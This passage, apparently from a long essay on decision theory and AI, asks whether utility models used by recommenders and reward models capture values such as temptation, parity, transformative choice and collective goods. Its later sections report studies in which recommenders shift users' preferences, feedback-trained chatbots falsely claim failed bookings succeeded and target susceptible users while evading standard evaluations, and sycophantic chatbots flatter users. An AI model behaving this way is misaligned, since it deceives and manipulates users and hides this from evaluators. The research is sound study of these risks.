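*Set betweenness*, one of the four axioms, also excludes some attitudes. It requires that if someone prefers one menu to another, a menu combining the two is no better than the first and no worse than the second. Adding an option that she ranks lower and does not intend to choose can therefore never improve a menu. Ana might violate this during Lent by preferring a canteen that serves soup and lamb stew to one that serves only soup, because going without stew is a sacrifice only if she could have eaten it. Sen has made a similar point about the difference between fasting and starving.

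Temptations can also add up. A dieter might cope with crisps or with ice cream but not with both, so a menu offering both is worse than a menu offering either one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that their axiom rules this out. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that it also excludes other plausible kinds of temptation. In *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2015) change the model so that self-control weakens when temptation is present. Their dieter might choose salad over pasta, but choose pasta when cake is also available. This breaks the weak axiom, as Ana's choice of salad on Thursday did.

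### Keeping options open

Gul and Pesendorfer took the idea of ranking menus from the economist David Kreps, who had used it in 1979 to study people who want more options. Imagine that Ana must choose on Monday which canteen to book for Friday. She thinks she is equally likely to want soup or stew by then. She values the dish she turns out to want at 10 and the other at 4. A canteen with only one of the dishes is worth 7 to her on average, and a canteen with both is worth 10. In general, if $p_s$ is the probability that she will have tastes $s$, the value of a menu is

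$$U(A) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x).$$

Kreps proved that someone's ranking of menus fits a formula of this type under two conditions. Adding options must never make a menu worse, and options that don't improve a menu must still not improve it after other options are added. He could infer a suitable set of future tastes from her ranking without asking her about them.

That inference can go wrong when people value freedom for other reasons. A woman who is certain she will never leave her church may still oppose a law against leaving it. Kreps's formula can reproduce her preference for being free to leave, but only by assigning some probability to a future in which she wants to go. She would say that there is no such future, and that nobody has the right to make the decision for her. The mistake is harmless if the formula is only used to predict how she will vote on the law, but a recommender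 that relied on it might start sending her articles about how to leave.

### Options on a par

Many philosophers think the completeness axiom is false for difficult choices, where a person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. For example, a woman deciding whether to become a clarinettist or a barrister may prefer neither career to the other. If she were indifferent, an extra £500 a year as a barrister would make her prefer that career. It probably would not, even though she would rather be a barrister with the extra money than without it, so it seems that she was not indifferent.

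The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can still be comparable. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor, so those two are comparable. We can imagine a series of sculptors from the talentless one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang thinks no small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. Since neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal, she says they were *on a par*.

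Her argument resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to make a difference. Some philosophers, including John Broome, therefore think that such comparisons are merely vague.

Economists can represent the clarinettist's problem whichever view is right. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that much of expected utility theory still holds without the completeness axiom. One method uses several utility functions, like the separate scales for the student's three careers. With two functions, one giving more weight to fulfilment and the other to security, the clarinet might score 8 and 4, and the law 5 and 7. The extra £500 raises the law to 5.1 and 7.1. That beats the original legal career on both scales, but it still beats the clarinet on only one.

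Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend several tools like this for AI. One represents utility as a range instead of a single number. Another, the conditional preference network, records preferences that hold only in certain circumstances, such as wanting white wine with fish. They also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

Someone without a complete ranking could trade herself into a worse position. The woman might swap the better-paid legal career for the clarinet, since she prefers neither, and then swap the clarinet for the ordinary legal career for the same reason. She would have lost £500 a year. She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing any swap that would leave her with something worse than that.

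The mathematics can therefore express the absence of a ranking, but not what Chang finds most important about it. She thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one and so give themselves a reason for choosing it. A model with several utility functions can't distinguish this commitment from picking at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closer by proposing to model decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, then tries to trade these evaluations off against one another, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. This would let a model record how the person decided, although it would still have to learn that from something besides her final choice.

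### Values a person does not have yet

Some choices involve values that a person will acquire only by making the choice. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a woman deciding whether to have her first child cannot know what being a parent would be like for her, and that having a child may change what she cares about. The woman therefore cannot assign a utility to parenthood by imagining it, as she might with a holiday.

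She could use the average satisfaction of parents who resemble her. Paul replies that this would mean setting aside her own point of view on one of the most personal decisions of her life. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to discover what sort of person she would become. Wanting to discover this is itself a preference, so this part of Paul's answer fits within decision theory.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a more formal repair in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He takes a weighted average of the utilities of a person's present and future selves. Suppose the woman's present self values a life with children at 2 and a life without them at 6. If she has a child, her later self will value that life at 9, and if she does not, her later self will value her childless life at 6. With equal weights, having children scores 5.5 and not having them scores 6. If she gives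 her future self 60 per cent of the weight, having children scores 6.2 and becomes the better choice. But to use the formula, she has to choose the weights and estimate how a self she has never been will feel.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who are trying to acquire a value. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although she finds it hard to stay awake through a symphony. She may promise herself chocolate if she listens to the end. The student thinks the music is worth loving for reasons she cannot yet fully appreciate, and she needs the class to help her understand them.

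An economist could say, as Stigler and Becker did about opera, that the student is investing in her ability to enjoy music later. This would explain why she enrolled, but it leaves out that she regards her present taste as a fault to correct and not just as a starting point. A music service would correctly infer from what she skipped that she disliked symphonies at the time. To help her, it would have to give more weight to symphonies, which she has hardly begun to enjoy, than to the songs she plays every day.

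This example supports the critics more strongly than the examples of manners and temptation. Utility theory can represent what the music will mean to the student as a number, but neither she nor an observer can work out that number while she is still deciding. Even if the observer knew all her past choices, they would help little, because she made them before she had the value.

### A platform that its users would pay to lose

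Other values concern what a whole group does. No individual can choose whether a social media platform exists, so people's choices don't normally show whether they would rather live without it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found a way to offer that choice to more than 1,000 American college students.

They first asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers would later pick an offer at random and pay it to a student only if it was at least as high as the figure she had named. They then repeated the question, telling students to assume that the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to stop in return for payment. Finally, they asked how much each student would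 pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at the university, including her, to stop together.

| What current users were valuing for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Access, if everyone else carries on | $55 | $47 |
| Access, if the others have been asked to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Having the platform on campus at all | −$24 | −$6 |

The average user wanted $55 to leave TikTok on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave their platform. A later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), adds the students who did not use the platforms. With them included, the average payment people would make for everyone to leave rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

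Bursztyn and colleagues explain these results with a utility function $u(x, X)$, in which $x$ is 1 if the student uses the platform and 0 if she does not, and $X$ is the share of other people who use it. Economists usually measure what a product is worth to her by

$$u(1, X) - u(0, X),$$

which compares using the platform with being left out of it. To find out whether she is better off because the platform exists, we need

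$$u(1, X) - u(0, 0),$$

which compares using it with a world in which nobody does. The difference between the two measures is the harm of being left out. For TikTok, the averages imply that this harm is about $79 over four weeks, since it turns a value of −$24 into one of $55. When the researchers asked people why they still used a platform they wanted to be rid of, the most common answer was fear of missing out. On Instagram, 76 per cent gave it as their main reason.

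The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies. Students valued the apps highly even when asked whether anyone on campus should have them.

The exact sums are less certain. The students knew that a joint departure would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of their university, and those asked about Instagram put the chance of this at about 45 per cent on average. Students who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so their doubts probably do not explain the result. But only about half of those who started the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students willing to give up an app for a month may like it less than others. What students said also differed from what they would pay. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared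 with 57 per cent of Instagram users.

This experiment is among the best evidence that some of the values systems omit could in principle be included. The students' preference to be rid of TikTok fits in a utility function, and they expressed it in choices about real money. It is missing from TikTok's logs because the app never offers anyone that choice. A student who spends two hours a day on TikTok shows only that she prefers using it to being left out.

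Edelman and colleagues would still object that such a function turns a shared good into a private one. They argue that preference-based models are poor at explaining customs like applause, which conveys appreciation because people share an understanding of what clapping means. A modeller could give each person a private reward for clapping, but this would not explain why clapping counts as thanks. They also note that many people decide whether to vote by asking what would happen if everyone in their position stayed at home.

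The objection applies to the students too. One might pay $24 because she is tired of worrying about what she has missed. Another might pay the same amount because she thinks students ought to spend more time talking to one another. A version of TikTok that caused less anxiety would satisfy only the first student.

### When any choice can be made consistent

Several of these repairs work by describing outcomes in more detail. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome asked what would happen if there were no limit to this. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs his example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountaineering to stay there would make him look like a coward.

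Maurice's preferences form a circle, so they seem irrational. He can remove the circle by treating "staying at home when I could have gone to Rome" and "staying at home when I could have gone mountaineering" as different outcomes. He then ranks the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second. Broome worries that anyone could do this with any preferences. The requirement to be consistent would then be empty, because nobody could break it.

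Counting the same dish as a different outcome on each menu would prevent a machine from learning to predict people's choices. A canteen with ten dishes can offer 1,013 different menus of two or more. If soup is the same outcome on every menu, a few dozen choices may be enough to work out most of Ana's ranking. But if soup is a different outcome on each menu, a utility function can fit any record of her choices by giving 1 to whatever she took and 0 to everything else. A machine that had watched her choose from 1,012 of the menus would then have no basis for predicting her choice from the last one.

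Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding greed is a good reason for a preference, so we can distinguish the last apple from other apples. The day being Thursday usually isn't a good reason, so Ana's soup counts as the same outcome from day to day unless something else about Thursday matters to her. This rule prevents empty redescription, but it requires someone to judge which preferences are rational. Many decision theorists want to avoid such judgements because they hold that people may prefer anything as long as their preferences are consistent.

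The philosopher James Dreier tried to spare them this by asking Maurice what he cares about. If Maurice had never noticed the circle, his preferences would be irrational after all. If he does care which trip he turned down, he should be able to say that he prefers staying at home in place of Rome to going mountaineering, although nobody could offer him that choice. Mamou replies with the example of a woman whose preferences form the same circle for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but in Rome she gets homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences make sense, yet she would fail Dreier's test because she would still choose skiing over staying at home.

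Mamou concludes that decision theory starts with the options already described, and that we need a separate theory of how people represent their options. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about economists who disregard choices made under addiction or without full information. Someone has to decide what counts as addiction and how much information is enough, and preferences don't determine either.

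Broome's argument weakens the critics' claim that some values cannot be written as preferences, since almost any pattern of choice can be written that way if the options are redescribed enough. But this gives the defenders only limited support, because a model's usefulness comes from its restrictions on which differences between options matter, and modellers get those restrictions from their knowledge of what people have reason to care about.

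### What deployed systems record

The newest recommenders already redescribe without limit. Meta's sequence model treats every history as a new situation, so it could represent the last apple and Maurice's trips as easily as Ana's Thursdays. It avoids Broome's problem because it has learned from the actions of huge numbers of people and makes similar predictions for similar histories. It therefore generalises by statistical resemblance rather than by reasons. Trained on many similar dinners, it might predict that a guest will leave the last apple, but whether it would also predict that she will leave the last chair depends on the data.

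Other repairs are much rarer in the systems that companies have publicly described. The table compares each repair with its closest equivalent in those systems.

| Value | Formal repair | Nearest thing in published systems |
|---|---|---|
| Manners and rules | Remove forbidden options, then choose the best of the rest | X removes posts from blocked accounts before ranking; OpenAI's Model Spec rules out some answers |
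| Wishes about one's own desires | Rank menus as well as items | Time limits, where an app offers them; X's formula scores posts one at a time |
| Options kept open | Average over possible future tastes | X spreads out similar posts, by amounts that the company sets |
| Values with no common scale | Several utility functions | None in X's total or in a standard reward model, which both give a single number |
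| Values not yet held | Weigh present and future selves | None; YouTube's surveys ask about videos that people have already watched |
| Collective goods | Utility that depends on what others do | None; live tests compare versions of a platform that everyone else is still using |

X's treatment of blocked accounts has the same structure as Bossert and Suzumura's repair, and it works because the user states the rule herself. But a block is a simpler kind of rule than the one about the last apple, because it applies whatever else is in the feed.

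Some of the missing repairs would be easier to add than others. A platform could treat a viewing limit that someone sets on Sunday as a choice between menus and give it more weight than what they watch on Monday. It could do this with Gul and Pesendorfer's formula and data it already has. Using several scores instead of one would be a larger change, because a feed has to put its posts in some order even when the scores rank them differently. A company would have to run an experiment like Bursztyn and colleagues' with its own users to learn whether they would rather nobody had the app.

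Reward models have a different limitation. Their input includes the whole request, so their scores can reflect anything a user mentions. If Ana tells a chatbot that she is keeping Lent, a good reward model will score a recipe for lamb stew lower than it otherwise would. But when annotators split evenly over two answers, the standard formula gives both the same score, whether the annotators were indifferent or thought the answers were good in ways they could not compare. Under that formula, a slight improvement to either answer should make it the favourite. The woman choosing between the clarinet and the law would deny that this holds for her options.

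## Do these models change the people they describe?

A reward model that treats an even split as indifference does not change the annotators' values. The canteen's records leave out Ana's fast, but she can go on fasting. Some critics make the more serious charge that systems built on incomplete models of people gradually erode the values those models leave out.

A canteen could do this in several ways. If diners who like chips spend more, software that maximises sales might keep offering chips until more people like them. A canteen app might award points for healthy lunches, and Ana might come to care more about her points than about Lent. Or the manager, who used to ask new employees about religious diets, might stop asking because the software doesn't use the answers. Ana's values would not have changed in that case, but the canteen would no longer provide for them.

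### Theories that could become true

The worry that behaviourist models change people is older than AI. In *The Human Condition* (1958), the philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that the trouble with behaviourist theories was "not that they are wrong but that they could become true". She distinguished action, in which people start something new and show who they are, from behaviour, in which they do what others expect. She thought behaviour was replacing action as societies grew larger and organised themselves around jobs and consumption. Statistics suit such a society because they describe what large numbers of people usually do, with rare deeds counted as deviations. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Machine Man and Man Machines* (2013) quotes her fear that people would settle into "tranquilized", merely functional behaviour.

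Arendt's remark was about a whole civilisation, and no experiment could confirm or refute it. But it matters in practice to anyone who models people. If a model predicts its users better each year, the model may be improving or the users may be getting easier to predict, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) describes a model that changed the market it was meant to describe. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Traders in Chicago began to carry sheets of prices calculated from it. They bought options priced below the sheet and sold options priced above it, which pushed market prices towards the formula's. Sociologists call it *performativity*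 when people's use of a theory helps make the world fit it.

The fit broke down after the stock market crash of October 1987. Some funds had been using a strategy, derived from the same theory, that required them to sell as prices fell. The theory assumes that prices move smoothly, but heavy selling of this kind can make them jump. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title word for cases where using a model undermines its assumptions. They also point out that people in finance can often foresee a model's effects. Some institutions adopted models of wild price swings to make such swings less likely.

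In *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to the word "performativity". Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it, but nobody can make option prices match a formula just by stating it. Traders had to act on the formula, so it changed prices through ordinary cause and effect. If he is right, we have to find out case by case who uses a model and how it affects them. Option prices were unusually easy to change because they consist of what traders bid, and traders could use the formula without changing what they wanted from life.

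### Does studying economics make people selfish?

If anyone were to grow into the economists' picture of a person, we might expect it to be people who study economics. Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, let people keep some money or put it into a fund that benefited their whole group. Graduate students of economics put in about 20 per cent on average, compared with 49 per cent for other participants. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, found that economics students betrayed their partners in about 60 per cent of prisoner's dilemma games, and other students in about 39 per cent. (In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does.)

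These differences do not show that the courses caused the selfishness, because selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. Frank and colleagues therefore asked students, at the start and end of a term, whether they would return a lost envelope of money. Students' answers became less honest more often in a class taught by a specialist in game theory than in another economics class or an astronomy class. But the questions were hypothetical. When Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left real envelopes containing ten dollars in classrooms, economics students returned 56 per cent of theirs and other students returned 31 per cent.

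Later researchers followed the same students over time. At the University of Zurich, students decide each term whether to give to two funds for other students. Frey and Meier (2003) found that economics students there gave less because less generous students chose the subject, and that studying it did not make them less generous. Bauman and Rose (2011) found the same for economics majors at the University of Washington, although students of other subjects gave less after taking an economics course. *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2021) compared students before and after four courses and found no discernible effect on their self-interest, whatever the course taught.

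Overall, the evidence favours selection over the idea that people become selfish just by learning a theory in which everyone is selfish. However, a term of lectures is a weak test of Arendt's worry, since she was concerned with how people live and work. A bank that rewards its staff as if they cared only about money might change them more than a textbook would, or it might attract people who were like that already.

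### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender system can influence people who have never heard of the theory behind it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied *induced preference shifts*, or changes in what users want caused by what the system shows them. They used simulated users because researchers cannot directly observe whether a real person's preferences have changed.

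In the simulation, each user's taste is a direction, like a compass bearing, and so is each post. The closer the two directions are, the more the user values the post. Users choose by the noisy rule behind most reward models, and after each choice their tastes drift a little towards ones that the feed seems likely to satisfy. The researchers also made users with some tastes choose more consistently than others. Consistency is measured by $\beta$, which ranges from about 1 at one bearing to 4 at another. If two posts differ in value by 1, a user picks the better one 73 per cent of the time with a $\beta$ of 1 and 98 per cent with a $\beta$ of 4. More consistent users therefore get more from their feeds and produce more engagement.

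One recommender was trained to maximise engagement in the next round only. Another was trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a series of rounds, and it moved users' tastes away from where they began and into one small region, although its instructions didn't mention changing them. The table shows the total value of the posts users chose, judged by three different sets of preferences.

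| Recommender | Preferences users had at the time | Preferences they started with | Preferences they would have had with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one round ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement would choose the recommender that plans ahead without a penalty. But the posts it led users to choose had slightly negative value by the standards those users started with. The recommender with the penalty got somewhat less engagement but did much better by both other standards.

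Carroll and colleagues also showed how a company might detect such shifts before releasing a system. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. Across the three standards together, a penalised system trained entirely on these predictions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users. The method needs a sufficiently accurate account of how people choose, so it has the same difficulties as inferring preferences from behaviour. It also uses a random feed to represent having no recommender, although months of random posts would change people's tastes too.

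The simulation shows that a recommender can benefit from changing its users without anyone intending it to. It cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers chose a set-up in which changing people benefited the recommender. They say nobody had yet measured how far it occurs in practice.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain when such a change is worthwhile for the system. The system loses something once, when it changes the person, but can benefit repeatedly afterwards. Suppose a platform loses ten minutes of a user's viewing by interesting him in a new kind of video, and he then watches two minutes more every day. A system that maximises viewing time would not do this if it planned three days ahead, but would if it planned a month ahead. More generally, they prove that in a simple class of cases, any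 system that plans far enough ahead will change users if changed users bring a higher average reward than unchanged users ever could.

Planning less far ahead does not fully solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, and a system that plans only for the short term does not account for the trust it loses later. YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

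### Targeting the users who reward bad advice

Chatbot developers face a similar problem if they train on the reactions of users instead of paid annotators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In some conversations, the simulated users rated a chatbot higher when it supported a harmful wish or hid a mistake, and the models learned to do both. One learned to tell customers it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

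The researchers then tried one setting in which only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible and rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language showed no difference from the original model, since they rarely involve the kind of person it treated badly. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking test, however, it led the chatbot to replace lying with talking customers out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

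A chatbot trained this way can seek out people who already reward what it does, so it does not have to change anyone's values. In one test, though, it made simulated users much more likely to do something harmful that they had been unsure about.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they accept that some of the simulated users' reactions were unrealistic. The 2 per cent finding makes this less of a weakness, because a few real people who react that way could be enough to produce the same effect. It also shows how averages can mislead a company, since satisfaction will be excellent if 98 users in 100 get good advice and the other two get dangerous advice that they like.

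### What happens when a real feed changes

Experiments on real platforms have often found much smaller effects than the simulations might suggest. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different posts, but the researchers detected no significant change in their political attitudes. In a companion study, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable effect on polarisation or any of the other attitudes they had planned to test.

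These were large randomised experiments, and they are strong evidence that changing someone's feed for three months does not transform their politics. They are weaker evidence about any effects that years of using a feed may already have had, because an influence that is hard to undo would produce the same result in such an experiment as no influence.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, tested the effects of switching between X's chronological and algorithmic feeds over seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative opinions on some current issues. Users who switched to the chronological feed did not shift the other way, probably because they kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither switch significantly changed which party people supported or how they felt about the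 other side.

More targeted changes to feeds can affect how people feel about the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered X users' feeds for ten days to show more or less content expressing hostility to political opponents. Users who saw more of it felt about two points colder toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw less felt about two points warmer.

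None of these experiments measured whether people came to care more or less about honesty, friendship or their religion. Political opinions are easier to survey, and party loyalty may be unusually stable. The results count against the idea that feeds easily change people, but they leave open whether a feed can change less firmly held traits, such as what people find funny or how long they can keep reading a book.

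### Chatbots that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found clearer effects in conversations about quarrels. They first gave 11 language models requests for advice and accounts of bad conduct. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some requests came from an online forum whose members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the figures may be out of date.

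The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants chatted with an AI about a real quarrel of their own. The chatbot sided with some participants and not with others.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, with a flattering reply | Willingness to make amends |
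|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of cases after a critical reply and 50 per cent after a flattering one. The critical replies mentioned the other person's point of view more often, which may explain part of the difference. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

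The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to take neutral answers as agreement, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the flattering chatbot making people less willing to apologise and how much from the critical one making them more willing. The effect in the live chats was also modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured it straight after the conversation.

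The experiments are better evidence that chatbots change people's beliefs about a quarrel than that they change people's values. A participant who refused to apologise may have valued her friend as much as ever but believed that she had done nothing wrong. If a chatbot tells her that she was right after every quarrel, she may lose the habit of asking whether she was at fault, but a single conversation cannot show whether this happens.

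Participants rated the flattering replies between 9 and 15 per cent higher in quality and were more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Many called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". A developer who trained on those ratings would make the next model more flattering, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### When a score becomes the goal

People can also change themselves to fit a measure, even when no system has learned to push them. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners with a friend when they had not reached their daily targets. The wristbands gave them a number for steps but not for friendship, and Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than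 art or friendship.

*Value capture*, as he defines it, starts with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing. They encounter a simpler version of those values, often a number, in their surroundings and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to themselves. Someone who uses a step count as a rough guide, and checks every few months whether she feels better, is not a case of value capture, because she still judges the number by what she wanted from it.

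In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, people keep describing their values as before but apply them using a metric. An academic might say all her life that she cares about truth and understanding, but come to judge each of her papers by its citation count. A survey of her values would miss this change, because it is in how she decides whether she has lived up to them.

His main evidence about real people comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings of the magazine *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, choosing a school often made students think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most prospective students in the online discussions the sociologists sampled seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Some had good practical reasons, since employers also read the rankings. Online discussions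 also probably attract the applicants most anxious about rank, so the share who were captured is uncertain.

Nguyen agrees that value capture is often voluntary and sometimes worthwhile. Many people buy a Fitbit, for example, because they want its help to exercise more. But he objects that the designers of a metric have to choose something that is easy to count and means the same for everybody, while people do better with values they have adjusted through their own experience. When he took up rock climbing, he aimed for ever harder climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he aimed to climb gracefully instead.

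Social media platforms constantly give their users metrics of this sort. X's model predicts whether a user will "like" a post, and the post's author can see the likes as a score. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), which introduces Nguyen's recent book *The Score*, mentions people who join a platform to connect with others and become obsessed with how they are doing on it. If an author starts writing whatever gets the most likes, a model that represents her as someone who wants likes will become more accurate because she has moved towards its description of her, as Arendt feared.

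### What institutions stop asking for

The rankings changed the law schools as well as the students. According to Espeland and Sauder, some schools had existed mainly to train researchers or corporate lawyers, and others to serve poor communities nearby. The ranking formula gave a great deal of credit for admitting students with high marks and test scores, and none for serving a community. A school that kept to its mission fell in the rankings, and then lost donations and applicants. Most of the schools eventually changed their admissions and teaching to suit the formula.

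Nguyen points out that the administrators may have dismantled the old mission while still believing in it, because keeping it hurt their ranking. A value can therefore disappear from an institution while everyone who works there still holds it. Neither interviews with the staff nor a model of their preferences would reveal the loss.

Sometimes an institution adopts a metric without any such pressure. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments mostly ignored the report and competed to rise in the ranking, though there was no reward for rising. Nguyen takes this account from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry and treats it as value capture of whole governments.

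AI could have similar effects on institutions, though the evidence for this is thinner. For example, AI judges might replace annotators who might have objected to a question, and a government that relied on a model like Restrepo's might compensate workers for lost income without asking whether they missed being needed. In both cases, interviews could recover the missing value if someone still thought to hold them, but a captured value is harder to recover because the person may no longer report it.

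Metrics can also reveal neglected values, as YouTube's viewer surveys did. The harm comes when people decide to treat a measure as complete.

### By whose standard is a change a loss?

A decision theorist can accept all this evidence and still ask why any of it is bad. People's tastes change throughout their lives, and few people regret that a child outgrows nursery rhymes. The axioms of expected utility theory constrain the preferences someone has at one time, not which preferences they should have next. If the couple with the Fitbits now prefer walking to opera, their holiday gave them what they wanted. We need some standard to call that a loss, and the obvious candidates are their old preferences and their new ones.

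Carroll and colleagues turned this question into mathematics in 2024. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an AI system one reward function. In theirs, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which the system's own actions can change. In their main example, a feed can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them, so showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and from then on each further one scores 100. If leaving him alone scores zero, three conspiracy theories in a row score

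$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100.$$

A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore turn him into a believer in conspiracy theories. Before the change, Bob would want the system never to show him these theories, even if he came to believe them, but afterwards he would want it always to show them.

The table sets out the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compared for deciding whose preferences count.

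| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The preferences the person has at each moment | It converts Bob if it has three rounds or more |
| The preferences the person ends up with | It converts Bob immediately, since he will approve afterwards |
| The preferences the person started with | If Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one, even if he changes his mind |
| The preferences the person would have had without the system | It cannot aim to help people improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
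| The preferences at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | It can often do nothing at all |
| The preferences the person has now, ignoring the future | It shows clickbait |
| One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and may pick badly |
| Every set of preferences the person could have, acting only if all of them favour it over inaction | It can often do nothing at all |

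Recommenders that plan ahead come closest to satisfying people's preferences at each moment. The usual way of training chatbots comes closer to satisfying the preferences people end up with, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Relying on people's original preferences can make them unhappy as well as keep them from changing, even though it looks like the safest rule. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

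No rule of this sort works everywhere, because the same numbers can describe cases that many people would judge differently. The numbers would not change if Bob were replaced by the student who cannot yet enjoy classical music, and the conspiracy theories by symphonies, with the first symphony scoring −100 and each later one 100. Many people would then want the system to go ahead. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat Bob and the student alike, so it must either allow the conspiracy theories or forbid the symphonies. The two cases differ in facts that the numbers leave out, such as whether the new beliefs are true, whether the person asked for help in changing, and whether she knew what was happening.

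Bob's original preferences might be unreliable too, so we can't simply defer to his earlier self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers will have to choose between systems that do very little and systems that act on somebody's judgement about which influences are acceptable. Their analysis assumes that the system already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they would change. A real system would have to guess, which strengthens the conclusion. They also note that their reward functions cannot directly express a wish about changing, such as the student's wish to love music or Bob's wish not to become a believer. Adding such wishes would help distinguish the two cases, as long as someone asked about them before the change.

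Some changes are losses by the person's own standard, which answers part of the decision theorist's question. The academic who judges her papers by their citations still says she wants to understand things, and she might be dismayed to see how she has been choosing her topics. We can call that a loss without imposing a value on her. The same is true of the people in the flattery experiments, if they went to the chatbot for an honest opinion.

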